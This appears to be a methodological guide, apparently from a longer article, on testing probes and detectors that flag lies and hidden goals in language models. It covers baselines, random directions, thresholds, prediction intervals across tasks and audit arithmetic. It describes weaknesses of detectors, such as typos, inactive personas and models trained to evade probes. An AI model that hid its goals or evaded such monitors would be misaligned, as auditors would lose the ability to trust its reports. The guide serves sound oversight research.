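Scores on familiar tasks can't even show when to stop collecting training data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, detectors trained on instructed lies reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on that kind of lie but 0.67 on others. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, AUROC kept rising on instructed lies but slowly fell on the others. By contrast, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes for hidden side tasks in the work of AI agents kept improving up to 153,000 training examples. The researchers drew these equally from 28 sources, so the extra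 examples were less likely to tie the probe to one kind of lie.

### Step 5: Compare with a decoder that sees only the wording

A classifier that counts words and letter sequences has no information about the world beyond its training labels, so a probe has to beat its accuracy before anyone can credit the model's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed this baseline for the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. It was near 50% for most of them but 97–99% for the two datasets of number comparisons, where a sentence that begins with "ninety-five is larger than" is usually true whatever follows. A probe's high accuracy within these two datasets is therefore little evidence of what the model represents.

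For transfer, the classifier trains on the same source tasks as the probe and takes the same test. The table shows accuracies for LLaMA-2 probes, with 50% as chance:

| Training data | Test data | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| cities and negated cities | negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
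| cities | negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are strong evidence of transfer, because the wording gives no help at all. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

For the first row, this is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94. The formula makes no sense for the last two rows, where the floor is well below chance. In the last row, the wording cues reverse because large numbers at the start make "larger than" true and "smaller than" false. The 13B probe's 7% could have the same cause, so an inverted score isn't necessarily evidence of how the model represents truth.

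The 35% in the third row has a different cause. The negated dataset repeats every pair of city and country with the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorized the original pairs gets them wrong. A probe with thousands of weights could fail in the same way. To prevent this, the test set should not contain any fact used in training, in any form.

Shuffling the labels doesn't replace this step, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the wording. For example, Garg found that the spelling of place names alone explains 61% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world, compared with 88–91% for earlier probes on LLaMA-2. Wu and colleagues used a much smaller set of cities, so this 61% baseline doesn't apply directly to their result, but their shuffled labels could not have ruled out that spelling contributed to it.

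For lies, the floor can be high. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* reports that detectors that saw only the question and the reply had AUROCs of 0.78 for Mistral's instructed lies and 0.91 for Gemma's. Using identical replies to the same question lowers this floor to 0.5. Garg notes that a stronger classifier could raise the floor. For a model's own errors, a probe on another model's activations provides a useful second floor, because it can detect how difficult the question is.

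### Step 6: Compare with random directions

The tester also scores the held-out task along 1,000 random directions, as Al Zami and colleagues did with identical denials. If the probe's AUROC doesn't exceed the 97.5th percentile of the AUROCs from these directions, there is no evidence from this comparison that training the probe helped.

A stricter test uses the grid from Step 2 to compare the probe with directions trained to detect persona, instruction, polarity or answer length. Each of these directions should detect the target less well than the probe does. If the direction for "told to deceive" detects lies equally well, the simplest explanation is that the probe is detecting the instruction.

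### Step 7: Carry the threshold over unchanged

The tester sets the threshold on the training tasks, for example at the score that 1% of their honest replies exceed. The tester then applies it unchanged to the held-out task and reports the catch rate and false-alarm rate there. A false-alarm rate far from 1% means the scores have shifted between tasks. If the false-alarm rate is still about 1% but the catch rate is low, the scores of the two classes overlap too much.

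A detector's catch rate can drop sharply while its AUROC barely changes. David and colleagues added about three ordinary typing errors to each prompt. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the catch rate at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. No change of threshold could restore both the 97.4% catch rate and the 1% false alarm rate.

Many published catch rates were measured without this step. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with other monitors of AI agents, they set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of the honest steps in the test data. That is a fair way to compare detectors, but a user with a new task doesn't have labels showing which steps are honest. They also worded the follow-up question differently for their two sets of agent tasks, because a less specific question raised false alarms in the longer tasks. For their test on hidden goals, they took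 the threshold from the training data, so that result is closer to what a user would see.

Confirming that a detector has a low false-alarm rate takes many honest examples. A test of 300 honest replies with no alarms is just enough to rule out a rate above 1% at 95% confidence. Even a 1% rate may be too high. At that rate, if one reply in 1,000 is a lie and the detector catches half of the lies, about 20 of every 21 alarms will be false. The honest examples should include fiction, code and role-play, since these will be common when the detector is in use.

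### Step 8: Count tasks, not examples

As an invented example, suppose a detector has AUROCs of 0.94, 0.91, 0.87, 0.82, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.62 on seven held-out tasks. Their mean is 0.80 and their standard deviation is 0.12. If each task has 500 lies and 500 honest replies, the uncertainty from the examples alone gives a 95% interval for the mean of about 0.79 to 0.81. But this interval only describes the average over these seven tasks, and a user wants to know the AUROC on a new task.

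If tasks vary according to a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for one new task is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation between tasks, n is the number of tasks, and t is 2.45 for seven tasks. The second part is 2.45 × 0.12 × 1.07 = 0.31, so the interval reaches down to about 0.49. A detector that averages 0.80 could therefore do no better than guessing on the next task.

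The upper end of the interval would be 1.11, but an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the bell curve is only a rough fit. If we first convert each AUROC to a separation d, using AUROC = Φ(d/√2), then compute the interval for d and convert its ends back, we get 0.39 to 0.98. The lower end is below 0.5, so this interval doesn't rule out an inverted score on the eighth task either.

Testing on more tasks has limited benefit. With the same mean and standard deviation, the lower end of the simple interval would be 0.55 with 30 tasks and 0.56 with unlimited tasks. To raise it further, the detector has to perform more evenly across tasks. For seven tasks with a mean of 0.80, a lower end of 0.70 would require a standard deviation below 0.04.

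The interval also assumes that the tested tasks resemble a random sample of the tasks people will use the detector on. Researchers usually test on tasks they have labels for, so the true range is probably wider. The results of the seven tests also aren't fully independent, because their training sets overlap. David and colleagues likewise found that their scores varied mainly with which dataset they left out.

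### What a pass would justify

Passing all eight steps supports a limited claim, for example that the detector catches at least 60% of this model's lies, with a false alarm rate of about 1%, on tasks like those tested. Further training can change the directions the detector depends on, so each new version of the model requires repeating at least the last steps.

A pass would support what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope, that a detector can serve as one auditing tool among several even if it responds to something that only accompanies lying. A pass alone would not support their strong hope, high confidence about what a model believes.

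A simple calculation shows how much more the strong hope requires. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal and is lying when it denies this. The detector flags 70% of such lies and 1% of honest denials. If it doesn't flag the denial, the probability of a hidden goal falls to

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 3.3%

With a catch rate of 40%, the probability of a lie falls only from 10% to 6.3% when the detector raises no flag. If the detector is at chance on this kind of lie, flagging 1% of lies and 1% of honest answers, the probability stays at 10%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the catch rate for a kind of lie that nobody has labeled, and the wide prediction interval leaves that rate uncertain. Asking more questions helps only if the detector's misses are independent, and a wrong probe direction would make it miss for the same reason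 every time.

A detector that passes has also been tested only on the states the model was in at the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that a probe may have nothing to detect if harmful behavior belongs to a persona that isn't active during an audit. The test lies also don't include any from a model trained hard enough to evade the detector. Cooney and colleagues suggest, as an important next step, having one team train models to lie undetected while another tries to catch them.
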